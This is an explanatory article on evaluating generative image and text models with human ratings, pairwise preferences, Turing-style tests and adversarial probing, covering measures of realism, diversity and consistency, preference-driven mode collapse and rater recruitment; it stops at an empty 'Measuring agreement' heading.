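# Evaluating generative models with human ratings, pairwise preferences, Turing-style tests and adversarial probing: how to combine them and how to choose

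## What people are asked to judge, and the four ways of asking

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, video or sound, usually in response to a written request (a prompt). Its developers train it on a large collection of examples so that it learns to produce similar material. ChatGPT produces text, and DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, both from 2022, produce images.

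Evaluating a generative model is harder than marking an arithmetic test, because most prompts have no single right answer. Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, ran into this problem with Smart Reply, a Google email feature that suggests short answers to incoming messages. Two replies can suit a message equally well without sharing any words, so a score based on overlap with a reference answer will mark down good replies. The same problem arises with pictures, since a brick terrace and a timber farmhouse are both correct responses to "a house".

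The usual response is to ask people. Human-in-the-loop evaluation is any evaluation in which people's judgments are part of the measurement, alone or alongside automatic scores. Asking people still doesn't provide an answer key, though. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare the task to measuring democracy or media bias, because the qualities of interest are abstract, people dispute what they mean, and there is no agreed set of labels to check a result against. The results therefore depend a good deal on the exact question evaluators ask, and four kinds of question are in common use.

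### One prompt, four questions

Suppose a company's customers use version A of a text-to-image model, and the company is considering replacing it with version B. The company gives both versions the prompt "a house" many times and collects the pictures. The table shows what a person would see and do under each method. The numbers are invented.

| Method | What the person sees and does | What comes back |
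|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Looks at one picture at a time and answers "How realistic is this house, from 1 to 5?" | An average score for each version, say 3.9 for A and 4.1 for B |
| Pairwise preference | Looks at one picture from A and one from B and answers "Which is better?" | A win rate, the share of comparisons that a version wins, say 58% for B |
| Turing-style test | Looks at one picture, which may be a photograph or the model's work, and answers "Real or generated?" | An error rate, where 50% means that people are guessing |
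| Adversarial probing | Writes prompts of their own, trying to make the model fail | A list of failures, sometimes with the number of attempts behind it |

These measures can't be converted into one another. A win rate of 58% could come from comparing two excellent versions or two dreadful ones, because people chose only which picture they liked more. A rating of 4.1 depends on what each rater takes a 4 to mean. The real-or-generated question requires genuine photographs to mix in, and it makes little sense for a house in the style of a children's cartoon, which nobody would take for a photograph however well the model drew it. A list of failures proves that failures exist, but it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary customer would meet one, because the people who compiled it were looking for them.

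Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023), in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, asked 540 people in 27 countries to rate pictures of ten common things, including houses, generated by DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion. The study used direct rating on a five-point scale with an unusual criterion, which for houses was how well the picture reflected the houses where the participant lived. When the prompt named no country, the average rating across the ten things was 3.35 among American participants and nearly as high among Indian participants, but only 1.95 among Japanese participants and 1.94 among Greek participants. The average was below 3 in 25 of the 27 countries.

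The survey also asked how realistic the pictures looked. A study with only that question would probably have missed the gap between countries. The two sets of ratings did correlate, which may mean that people rate realistic pictures higher even on questions unrelated to realism. The comparison between the two models also depended on the prompt. Their ratings did not differ significantly when the prompt had no country name. Adding the country raised DALL·E 2's average by 1.44 points and Stable Diffusion's by only 0.75.

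### Realism, diversity and consistency

Most of what evaluators want to know about a picture, or a set of pictures, concerns realism, diversity or consistency. *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* (Astolfi, Careil and colleagues, 2024) treats these as separate goals. Realism, also called quality or fidelity in research papers, is how closely an output resembles genuine examples of its kind. Diversity is how much a model's outputs vary, for one prompt or across many. Consistency is how well an output matches its prompt.

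The prompt "a yellow house with three chimneys and no front door" would test consistency properly, whereas "a house" hardly tests it, because almost any building would match that description.

Diversity is harder to judge because a single picture can't show it. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) describes a common failure in which an image generator produces the same output every time. If that output is an attractive picture of a house, a person who sees it once will rate it highly, prefer it to a clumsier rival and perhaps take it for a photograph. To assess diversity, evaluators have to show people a grid of pictures or measure it some other way. Astolfi and colleagues suspect that neglecting diversity has affected image models, because developers have mostly optimised them for human preference, which one attractive, accurate picture can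 satisfy.

### Reliability and validity

An evaluation is reliable if repeating it would give the same result, and valid if it measures the property it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow the short versions "can it be repeated?" and "is it right?" from political science.

Their simplest example is height. If someone measures a friend with a ruler many times, each measurement will be slightly too high or too low, but the average will approach the true height. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, men by more, so collecting another thousand profiles only makes the wrong average more precise. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory to language models used as judges, makes the same distinction between random error, which reduces reliability, and systematic error, which reduces validity.

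A measure can therefore be reliable without being valid. Jacobs and Wallach give an example from American health care, where hospitals use risk models to choose patients for extra support. Many of these models use the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. This measure is reliable, because anyone who adds up the same bills will get the same total. But Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different costs because their access to care differed, and only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black.

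The house survey allows a similar mistake. If Basu and colleagues had recruited only Americans, they would have found an average near 3.35, and a second group of Americans a month later would probably have given much the same. That average would be a fine measure of how well the pictures match American surroundings but a badly wrong measure of how well the models depict the world, and evaluators could not detect the error from the American data alone. Because a number can be valid for one use and not for another, Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to re-examine validity whenever they use a questionnaire in a new setting.

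Rater agreement, the extent to which different people give the same judgment on the same item, is a separate matter. In the 27-country survey, an average of 81% of participants picked their country's most popular answer for flags and 41% did so for kitchens, where random answering would give about 20%. The lower figure may reflect the variety of kitchens within a country, which has only one flag, rather than careless answers.

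Wallach and colleagues trace weak validity to a step that evaluators tend to skip. Evaluators should turn a vague idea ("good pictures of houses") into an explicit definition, such as "pictures that resemble the houses where the viewer lives", before choosing an instrument, such as a five-point question. People who know nothing about machine learning can debate such a definition. If nobody writes one down, the choice of instrument implicitly decides what the idea means. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), warns that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading when the link between test and concept is weak.

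### Three meanings of "adversarial evaluation"

The fourth method in the table needs some untangling, because writers use "adversarial evaluation" for three different activities.

In some papers, adversarial evaluation means training a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to tell generated output from the real thing. A classifier that gets only 50% right cannot tell the two apart. The word "adversarial" comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and an opposing network tries to tell them from real ones. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017) credits Bowman and colleagues with the idea of using such an opposing network for evaluation.

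Kannan and Vinyals tried this on Smart Reply. They took a large set of emails with their replies, replaced the reply with a generated one in half of the pairs, and trained a second network as a classifier to spot the generated replies. It was right 62.5% of the time. The classifier had picked up known weaknesses of the system, including its overuse of stock answers such as "Thank you". It also relied so heavily on length that it favoured long replies that made no sense. Kannan and Vinyals had no evidence that a system able to fool the classifier would do better with human judges, which is a serious gap if the classifier is meant to replace those judges.

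Elsewhere the phrase refers to people writing test items that a model gets wrong. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), paid annotators tried to write natural language inference examples that the model would get wrong and another person would get right. The task is to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues built a public platform around the same procedure in *Dynabench* (2021) because, they argue, a system's worst case matters more than its average once people depend on it. They report that models that scored above 90% on older inference tests could not pass 50% on the later rounds of these items.

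This work produces a dataset that anyone can use to test the next model. But it requires a right answer for the second person to confirm, so it applies to "a house" only after someone narrows the question, for instance to whether the picture has the three chimneys the prompt asked for.

Red teaming is the broadest of the three. The American military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s when modelling the Soviet Union's behaviour, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), and computer security later adopted it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) defines the core of red teaming as methodically probing a system as an adversary would, and adds that with generative models it increasingly covers provoking undesired or incorrect responses of any kind. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that when ChatGPT appeared in November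 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they came from the military or cybersecurity. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, defined red teaming as a structured effort to find "flaws and vulnerabilities". Feffer and colleagues object that the definition leaves out who should take part, what resources they should have and which flaws count. The six exercises they examined differed widely on such points. Red-team reports on two models may therefore describe very different kinds of testing.

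Red teaming and writing trick items are both adversarial probing, because both involve someone searching for inputs that make the model fail. A classifier that tries to tell real samples from generated ones belongs with Turing-style tests, because it automates the human judge's task.

### From the imitation game to public leaderboards

The Turing-style test, the oldest of the four methods, predates generative models by decades. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly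 after five minutes of questions. That is an error rate of at least 30%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Researchers later revived the idea in a rougher form to test generated images. In *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks*, Denton, Chintala and colleagues (2015) showed 15 volunteers thumbnail-sized pictures for between a twentieth of a second and two seconds each, and asked them to click "real" or "generated". The volunteers judged about 40% of the new model's pictures to be real, compared with 10% for an earlier design.

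A year later Salimans and colleagues moved the test to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers told generated handwritten digits from real ones 52.4% of the time, which is close to guessing. With small colour pictures of objects and animals, they were wrong 21.3% of the time. Salimans and colleagues found that the results "change drastically" when annotators learn which answers they got wrong, because they become better at spotting flaws. The error rate therefore depends on the judges' training as well as on the model. *HYPE* (2019) describes the human evaluations of this period as ad hoc and offers a standardised test in their place.

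*Post Turing* (Tikhonov and Yamshchikov, 2023) recounts how, between 2020 and the end of 2022, new language models began to score 90% or more on several established benchmarks, which made those benchmarks less useful for telling models apart. Researchers turned to human judgments, increasingly comparisons of two outputs, and converted the results into rankings with the Elo system from chess. The best-known rankings of this kind come from Arena, a website where members of the public compare the outputs of AI models and vote for the better one. Arena now ranks image models too. In the last week of November 2026, ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 entered its text-to-image list in eleventh place with 1,296 points, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the rankings from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The digest includes a caution that the votes are anonymous and blind, and reflect users'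 subjective preferences rather than a test of absolute ability.

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, so he opened his paper by replacing it with one that an interrogator could answer. Evaluators do the same with "Is this a good model?", and Tikhonov and Yamshchikov acknowledge that people often choose pairwise preference to avoid criteria that nobody has managed to define.

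The replacement questions become a problem when their answers differ. Suppose version B always draws the same sunlit American house with a lawn, and draws it very well. It could win most of its comparisons with version A and pass for a photograph half the time. Raters in Athens might still give it a 2, and someone probing it might discover within minutes that "a house in Japan" produces the same lawn. All four results would be correct. A company that sells stock photographs to American estate agents could reasonably release version B based on the first two, but a publisher of geography textbooks should not use it.

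## Realism, diversity and consistency: what each means and how they conflict

The stock-photo company and the textbook publisher need different properties from a model, so an evaluator should decide which properties matter before choosing a method or recruiting raters. That depends partly on how many outputs for one prompt anyone will see, and whether it matters if they look alike. An estate agent who needs one picture for a brochure wants realism and consistency, and won't be affected if the model's other outputs would have been near copies. A game studio collecting ideas will look at dozens of pictures together, so near copies are of little use to it.

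The decision is hard to avoid because the usual ways of improving realism and consistency reduce diversity.

### Measuring each property

To measure consistency, Astolfi and colleagues used a question-answering score. A language model turns the prompt into simple questions, a second model answers them by looking at the picture, and the score is the share of answers that match the prompt. "A yellow house with three chimneys and no front door" might produce four questions: is there a house, is it yellow, does it have three chimneys, and is the front door missing? A picture with two chimneys and no other mistake scores 75%. For N pictures and Q questions, the formula is

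$$C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\mathbb{1}(\text{answer}_{ij}=\text{expected}_{i})$$

where the symbol 𝟙 equals 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise. The score is only as good as the model that answers the questions.

Diversity for a single prompt requires comparing pictures with one another. A feature extractor, f, is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content, and a similarity function, S, compares two such lists, giving 1 when they match completely. The measure is the average over all pairs:

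$$\bar{S}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}S(f(y_i),f(y_j))$$

A high average means that the pictures look alike, so lower is more diverse.

Precision and recall measure realism and diversity across a whole collection, with real photographs as a reference. Precision is the probability that a generated picture, y, falls within the region that real pictures occupy. Recall is the probability that a real picture, x, falls within the region that generated pictures occupy:

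$$\text{precision}=P(y\in\text{supp}(R)),\qquad \text{recall}=P(x\in\text{supp}(G))$$

Here R and G are the real and generated distributions, and supp means the region each one covers. If the reference photographs show 60 terraces and 40 farmhouses, and a model draws only flawless terraces, its precision is 100% and its recall is 60%. Astolfi and colleagues also measured realism prompt by prompt, as the average similarity between each generated picture and the most similar real picture for the same prompt.

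A model can score high on diversity across a collection but low on diversity within a prompt. PerCo, one of the models in the study, compresses an existing picture and then reconstructs it. It had the highest recall in its group because faithful copies of thousands of different photographs cover nearly everything in the collection. But ten reconstructions of the same photograph look almost identical, so it also had the lowest diversity per prompt.

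Many papers report a single number instead, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Software passes the real and generated pictures through Inception, an image-recognition network, and summarises each collection by its average, μ, and its spread, Σ, as if the features followed a bell curve:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_R-\mu_G\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_R+\Sigma_G-2(\Sigma_R\Sigma_G)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower distance is better. Blurry houses raise it by moving the average. A model that never draws farmhouses also raises it, because the spread shrinks and the average moves towards terraces. An evaluator who sees only the total distance can't tell which fault a model has, and a large enough gain in realism can hide a loss of variety.

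### How guidance and filtering narrow the results

Most of the image generators in these studies are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. Nearly all of them have a setting called the guidance scale, λ. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt, p, and another with an empty prompt, ∅, from the same noisy picture, z. The software then combines them:

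$$\hat{g}=g(z,\varnothing)+\lambda\,(g(z,p)-g(z,\varnothing))$$

The part in brackets is the change the prompt makes to the prediction. When λ is 1, the software uses the ordinary prediction for the prompt. When λ is 7.5, a common setting, it moves 7.5 times as far in the same direction.

In an idealised account, classifier-free guidance weights every possible picture by the probability that the prompt fits it, raised to the power λ. Suppose brick terraces and houseboats are equally common among pictures in general, and "a house" fits a terrace with probability 0.9 and a houseboat with probability 0.6. With λ at 1, terraces appear 1.5 times as often as houseboats. At 7.5, they appear about 21 times as often (1.5 to the power 7.5). Consistency improves because doubtful cases such as houseboats become rare, but diversity falls for the same reason. Realism probably improves because most of the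 pictures are then of familiar kinds with many training examples.

Astolfi and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Raising λ from 1.01 to 3 brought the largest gains in consistency. Beyond 7.5, most models gained no further realism, and at very high settings realism fell in all but two models.

Filtering pictures after they are generated has a similar effect. A company generates ten pictures for a prompt, ranks them with an automatic score for prompt match, and keeps the best m. The houseboat is likely to rank low even if the model drew it well, so the pictures the company keeps resemble one another more than the original ten did. An employee who picks favourites by eye may well narrow the set in the same way. In the experiments, filtering raised consistency faster than realism, and it reduced diversity less than guidance did. Older face generators had a comparable setting, truncation,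 which made generated faces harder to tell from photographs in the HYPE tests.

These settings complicate any comparison of two versions. If version A runs at a guidance scale of 3 and version B at 7.5, raters may be comparing the settings rather than the models.

### What newer image models gained and lost

One solution is to run every model at many settings and plot all the results. The best results form a Pareto front, where no property can improve without another getting worse. Astolfi and colleagues did this in 2024 for versions 1.5, 2.1, XL and XL-Turbo of latent diffusion, the design behind Stable Diffusion. XL-Turbo is a faster model derived from XL. They took captions from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and generated ten pictures for each of 5,000 captions to measure diversity per prompt, and one picture for each of 30,000 captions to measure precision and recall.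 All the measures were automatic.

Realism and consistency mostly rose together, and diversity fell as they rose. XL reached at least 95% on the question-answering score, but versions 1.5 and 2.1 gave the most varied pictures. XL-Turbo had the highest precision, but only slightly higher than version 2.1, and its recall was much lower. Three other models, which take a picture as well as text, showed the same conflict among pictures made from the same prompt, but not across the whole collection, where PerCo scored well on everything.

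The realism ranking depended partly on the feature extractor. XL scored poorly on precision, which used Inception features, but had the best realism per prompt, which used a different extractor. Astolfi and colleagues suggest that XL's images lacked fine detail and that Inception is sensitive to such detail.

They repeated the text-to-image experiment with prompts such as "a chair in Africa", covering 27 objects in six world regions. Version 1.5, the oldest model, appeared on the Pareto fronts of all six regions. Africa and West Asia had worse combinations of consistency and diversity than Europe, the Americas and Southeast Asia. XL brought Africa closer to Europe and the Americas on those two properties, but XL-Turbo lost that improvement. Overall, newer models narrowed the regional gaps in consistency, widened them in realism, and reduced diversity everywhere. The consistency score for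 these prompts measured only whether the object was present, so a European chair labelled as African would have passed.

All four text-to-image models came from one family, so they are weak evidence for a claim about newer models in general. Later work did find the same problem outside that family. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, found surprisingly little variation when they sampled repeatedly from XL-Turbo and from FLUX.1 schnell, a fast model by a different developer. They restored much of the variety by adjusting the starting noise, without retraining either model. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) describes another method, which makes pictures from Qwen-Image and Sana-1.5 more varied while barely changing how well they match the prompt. Developers who measure diversity can therefore recover some of what was lost with little effort.

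### Why scores for single outputs reward sameness

Human evaluation often fails to measure diversity. An average rating depends only on the scores of individual pictures. If a model generates ten different houses that each earn a 4, replacing them with ten copies of one house leaves the average at 4. If the houses earn different scores, replacing them all with copies of the best one raises the average. A win rate has the same defect when each comparison shows one picture from each version, and so does the error rate in a real-or-generated test.

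The defect does more harm when developers train a model to maximise such scores. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) analyses mathematically what happens when training rewards each picture separately. If a model's pictures fall into several groups, training keeps shifting weight towards the group with the highest average reward until that group has all the weight, however small its lead was.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on FLUX.1-dev in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They compared several methods of training it with a reward model, a program that predicts which pictures people will prefer. Higher is better in every column.

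| Training method | Predicted preference | Range of styles | Range of layouts | Range of lighting and tone | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 0.310 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.517 |
| D²-Align, with a corrected reward | 0.343 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.636 |

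Flow-GRPO produced the highest predicted preference but cut the original score for range of styles by three quarters. It also made prompt match worse, so the loss of diversity brought no gain in consistency. The prompts in this test specified a style or lighting, so the model had become worse at varying its pictures even when asked to.

The last row suggests that preference training need not cause such a loss, although Chen and colleagues designed both D²-Align and the diversity test. They attribute the loss to the reward model, which gives high scores to glossy pictures that people would rate lower.

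### Language models and familiar answers

Some of the narrowing may come from the human raters, even if the reward model is accurate. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators favour familiar text. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated as equally correct. The answer that was more probable under a base model (a language model not yet trained on instructions or preferences) tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated strength of this bias, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where zero means no bias.

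*Verbalized Sampling* includes a derivation of what this bias does in training. If π₀ is the base model's probability for an answer y, r is the answer's true quality, and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the base model, then the best policy under the training objective is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad\gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

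When two answers are equally good, the quality term cancels out. Suppose the base model tells one coffee joke twice as often as another that is just as funny. With γ at 3, the trained model tells the first joke eight times as often as the second. The arithmetic is similar to that of guidance, which also raises a probability to a power above one.

It is hard to establish how similar current language models' answers are. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per prompt from each. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same nine-word motto for a social media page.

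But a similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Answers to unrelated prompts score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a fairer one from answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of those pairs scored above roughly 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but much smaller than the first comparison implied.

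Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time written by 15 newer models compared it to a river. Those answers are very concentrated, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has a good sample of human answers to the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

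Preference training is probably not the only cause of low diversity. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested two open model families after each stage of training. Answers were already very similar after instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example requests and responses, and later stages made them only slightly more similar. In another experiment, they added a single metaphor comparing time to a sandwich to the training examples. The model did not pick up the sandwich metaphor and compared time to a river in 48% of its answers, which suggests that the habit came from the base model. The timing varies, though. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that one model lost most of its diversity at instruction tuning, while a related model lost it at preference training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion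 in LLMs* (2026) describes models with the opposite fault, whose answers vary more than the data they should match. Evaluators therefore have to measure each model's diversity directly.

Evaluators also have to word their prompts carefully. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking the model for several answers with their probabilities, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewordings such as telling the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés. Among the answers they could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%, although the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. A diversity score obtained with such a prompt would mislead a company whose customers just type "write a metaphor about time".

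### Asking people to judge variety

Showing raters a set of outputs lets them judge diversity, which single-output scores cannot measure, but asking "Which set is more diverse?" is nearly useless. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) tested this question in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, using sets for which they knew the right answer. One set might show roses in eight colours, and the other eight kinds of red flower. The roses are more diverse in colour, but a rater who is told only "flowers" could reasonably choose either set.

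Raters could answer left, right, equally diverse or unable to tell. The table shows how often they matched the known answer.

| What the raters were told to do | Sets of four pictures | Sets of eight pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Compare diversity, with no attribute named | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Compare diversity in a named attribute, such as colour | 82.5% | 53.3% |
| Count the variants of that attribute in each set, then compare | – | 77.9% |

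Without a named attribute, raters did about as well as if they had guessed at random among the four options. Naming an attribute was enough for sets of four pictures, but for sets of eight, raters also needed to count. The answer key was also flawed. In one set that was supposed to contain a wide range of chairs, every rater counted only three or four types, and on inspection the chairs looked alike.

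For the main study, the researchers used a language model to propose everyday concepts with an attribute for each, such as the colour of an apple or the species of a tree, and checked the list by hand, which gave 86 pairs. They generated 20 pictures per prompt from each of five models, drew random sets of eight, and had five raters judge each comparison by counting. Including the pilots, they collected 24,591 annotations from 20 people. A comparison took 32 seconds on average, so the full set took about 220 hours of work.

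Rater agreement was high, with Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8 for every pair of models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This may be largely because counting colours depends less on taste than judging beauty does. To rank the models, the researchers took the most common answer for each comparison, decided which model won each concept, and tested whether the number of concepts won differed significantly from an even split. Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 ranked highest, and no other model beat either of them. DALL·E 3 beat only Imagen 2.5, while Muse 2.2 and Imagen 2.5 beat none of the others. Dropping 12 concepts at random left these results unchanged, but with much smaller sets the test began to miss differences.

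The annotations also allowed a check on the Vendi Score, a popular automatic measure of diversity. It starts from a table K of the similarities between all n pictures in a set. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n (numbers that describe how the similarities cluster, and which add up to 1), then

$$\text{Vendi Score}=\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

The result works like a count of distinct pictures. Eight identical houses score 1, and eight completely dissimilar houses score 8. Four copies of one house and four of a completely different one score 2.

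The Vendi Score picked the same set as the raters about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, as the test excluded ties. When the raters' counts differed by more than four (about a quarter of cases), it agreed with them 80% of the time. Albuquerque and colleagues tried to focus the score on the right attribute by adding a question such as "What is the colour of the apple?" to the feature extractor's input, but this worked no more consistently than asking where the Eiffel Tower is. The Vendi Score therefore seems to measure overall visual variety, so it can detect repetitive outputs but can't tell whether outputs vary in the intended attribute. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model instructed to count as the raters did, matched the known answers more often than people did.

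### Do newer models vary less or more?

The newer models did well in this study, and Imagen 3 was significantly more diverse than Imagen 2.5. Astolfi and colleagues, however, had found that diversity fell from one version to the next. The results may differ because Astolfi and colleagues measured overall similarity between pictures, while this study counted variants of a single attribute. A model that varied the colour of the apple but repeated the composition and background could appear diverse by the attribute count but not by overall similarity.

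Two other results make that explanation less convincing. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) also looked at named attributes, but it tested open models similar to those in the 2024 study and found a decline. In the Albuquerque study, the newer models did better both with the raters and on Vendi Scores, which reflect overall similarity.

| Models | Overall similarity between pictures | Variety in a named attribute |
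|---|---|---|
| Open models: latent diffusion and, for the attribute test, FLUX.1-dev | Newer ones vary less (Astolfi and colleagues) | Newer ones vary slightly less (Teotia and colleagues) |
| Imagen, Muse, DALL·E 3 and Flux 1.1 | Newer ones vary more (Vendi Scores, Albuquerque and colleagues) | Newer ones vary more (human raters, Albuquerque and colleagues) |

The answer changes with the choice of models but not with the definition, so differences between the models are the likelier explanation. Their training data may differ, which could matter because Teotia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the balance of attributes in one model's training pictures and in its output. A company can also rewrite a customer's prompt before the model receives it, and adding "green" to some requests for an apple would raise diversity without any change to the model. The comparison is still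 rough, because FLUX.1-dev and Flux 1.1 are closely related but fall on opposite sides of the table, and because Teotia and colleagues' attribute scores are higher when variants are evenly balanced, while the human raters counted the number of variants.

Even when two properties conflict within one model, a newer model can improve one without losing the other. Albuquerque and colleagues found that Muse 2.2, Imagen 2.5 and Imagen 3 had the same average score for prompt match, 0.9591 out of 1, so Imagen 3 had gained diversity without losing consistency. They go too far in presenting this as evidence against a trade-off between diversity and fidelity, because they compared only three models and did not measure realism separately.

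Teotia and colleagues draw a distinction that matters more in practice, between the variety a model shows by default and its ability to vary when asked. Asked for "a table in a living room", every model they tested drew mostly wooden tables, but some could draw a glass one on request. The score for default variety fell from 0.815 for latent diffusion 2.1 to 0.799 for version 3.5 and 0.785 for FLUX.1-dev, while the score for varying on request rose from 0.299 to 0.374 and 0.326 respectively. Raising the guidance scale on a single model also lowered the first score and raised the second.

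However, models do not always follow the prompt. All the models put pillows on a bed "without pillows", and version 3.5 drew birds with closed wings by default but struggled when prompted for closed wings. If a textbook publisher's authors will write specific prompts such as "a stilt house in Cambodia", the publisher should test prompts of that kind and can largely ignore how varied the default pictures are. If the authors will type "a house" and accept any result, the publisher needs sets of pictures from that exact prompt and raters to count the kinds of house in them.

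## Rating outputs one at a time

The textbook publisher can use direct rating to judge realism or consistency, showing raters one picture at a time, but it has to show them sets of pictures to judge variety. A five-point question takes minutes to write, but the average rating can be wrong in ways that evaluators can't detect from the average alone. They therefore have to expect errors at each step and keep enough detail in the data to find them.

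### Criterion, instructions and scale

The evaluator first decides what raters should judge. "Quality" is a weak criterion because each rater decides what it covers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowd workers to score 900 texts, most of them by language models, from 1 to 5 for overall quality by any standard they liked. Another group answered yes-or-no questions about ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A text with false statements could therefore still score well, and someone who saw only the overall scores would not know that it contained them.

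The instructions then have to cover borderline cases. "Does the house have three chimneys?" is a better question than "Does the picture match the prompt?", but raters still need to know whether to count a chimney half hidden by a tree. If the instructions don't cover this, disagreement will cluster on such pictures, and the evaluator can find the gap by looking at the items with the most divided answers.

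Even when the criteria are clear, a rater's impression of one quality can affect their score for another. Hosking and colleagues paired some answers with the wrong request and told raters to judge truth regardless of the request. The mismatch made the answers irrelevant but no less true, yet raters reported more factual errors in them. In ordinary data, this effect makes scores on unrelated criteria rise and fall together. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several examples and a trained group of raters as partial remedies.

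The choice of scale may not affect reliability much. *GENIE* (2021) compared yes-or-no answers with a Likert scale (a numbered set of answers, such as 1 to 5) on three different days, and the results were broadly stable with both. The two differ more in what their averages mean. Yes-or-no answers give a plain fact, such as "70% of the pictures have three chimneys", but an average realism score of 3.7 has no such direct meaning. Yes-or-no questions therefore suit things a rater can check, and scales suit matters of degree. If nearly all the scores are 4 or 5, the scale leaves too little room to separate good versions from very good ones.

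### Recruiting raters and checking their work

Raters should resemble the people whose judgment matters, as the 27-country house survey showed. Many researchers recruit through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), researchers accepted only residents of the United States or Britain who spoke English as a first language, had attended college and had approval ratings of at least 95% on earlier work. Filters like these probably keep out some careless people, but they also determine whose tastes the ratings reflect.

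Many evaluators give raters an entrance test. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), participants compared how confidently two texts made the same claim. Before starting, they had to pick the majority's answer on at least four of five practice items. Such a test works when the question has a right answer. For a question of taste, it removes people with minority views, so the remaining raters will agree with each other more than customers would.

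Items with known answers, placed among the real ones, catch raters who stop paying attention later. The mismatched answers in Hosking and colleagues' study also served this purpose, and raters scored them below the matched answer more than 97% of the time. A picture of a bicycle under the prompt "a house" would also work. But easy checks catch only raters who aren't looking, so the evaluator also needs some checks as hard as the real task, such as a house with two obvious chimneys and an apparent third that is actually a ventilation pipe.

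A pilot with a few raters and a few dozen items will expose many of these problems, including errors in the answer key, while they are still easy to fix. In the main study, the evaluator has to control who rates what. If a lenient rater gets most of version B's pictures, B's average rises even if its pictures are no better. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) analysed nearly 140,000 ratings that professional translators gave to machine translations. Some translators were much harsher than others. Riley and colleagues recommend giving one rater every system's output for the same input, so that harshness affects all systems alike. They also recommend equal workloads, because many platforms let the fastest people do most of the rating.

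### Measuring agreement

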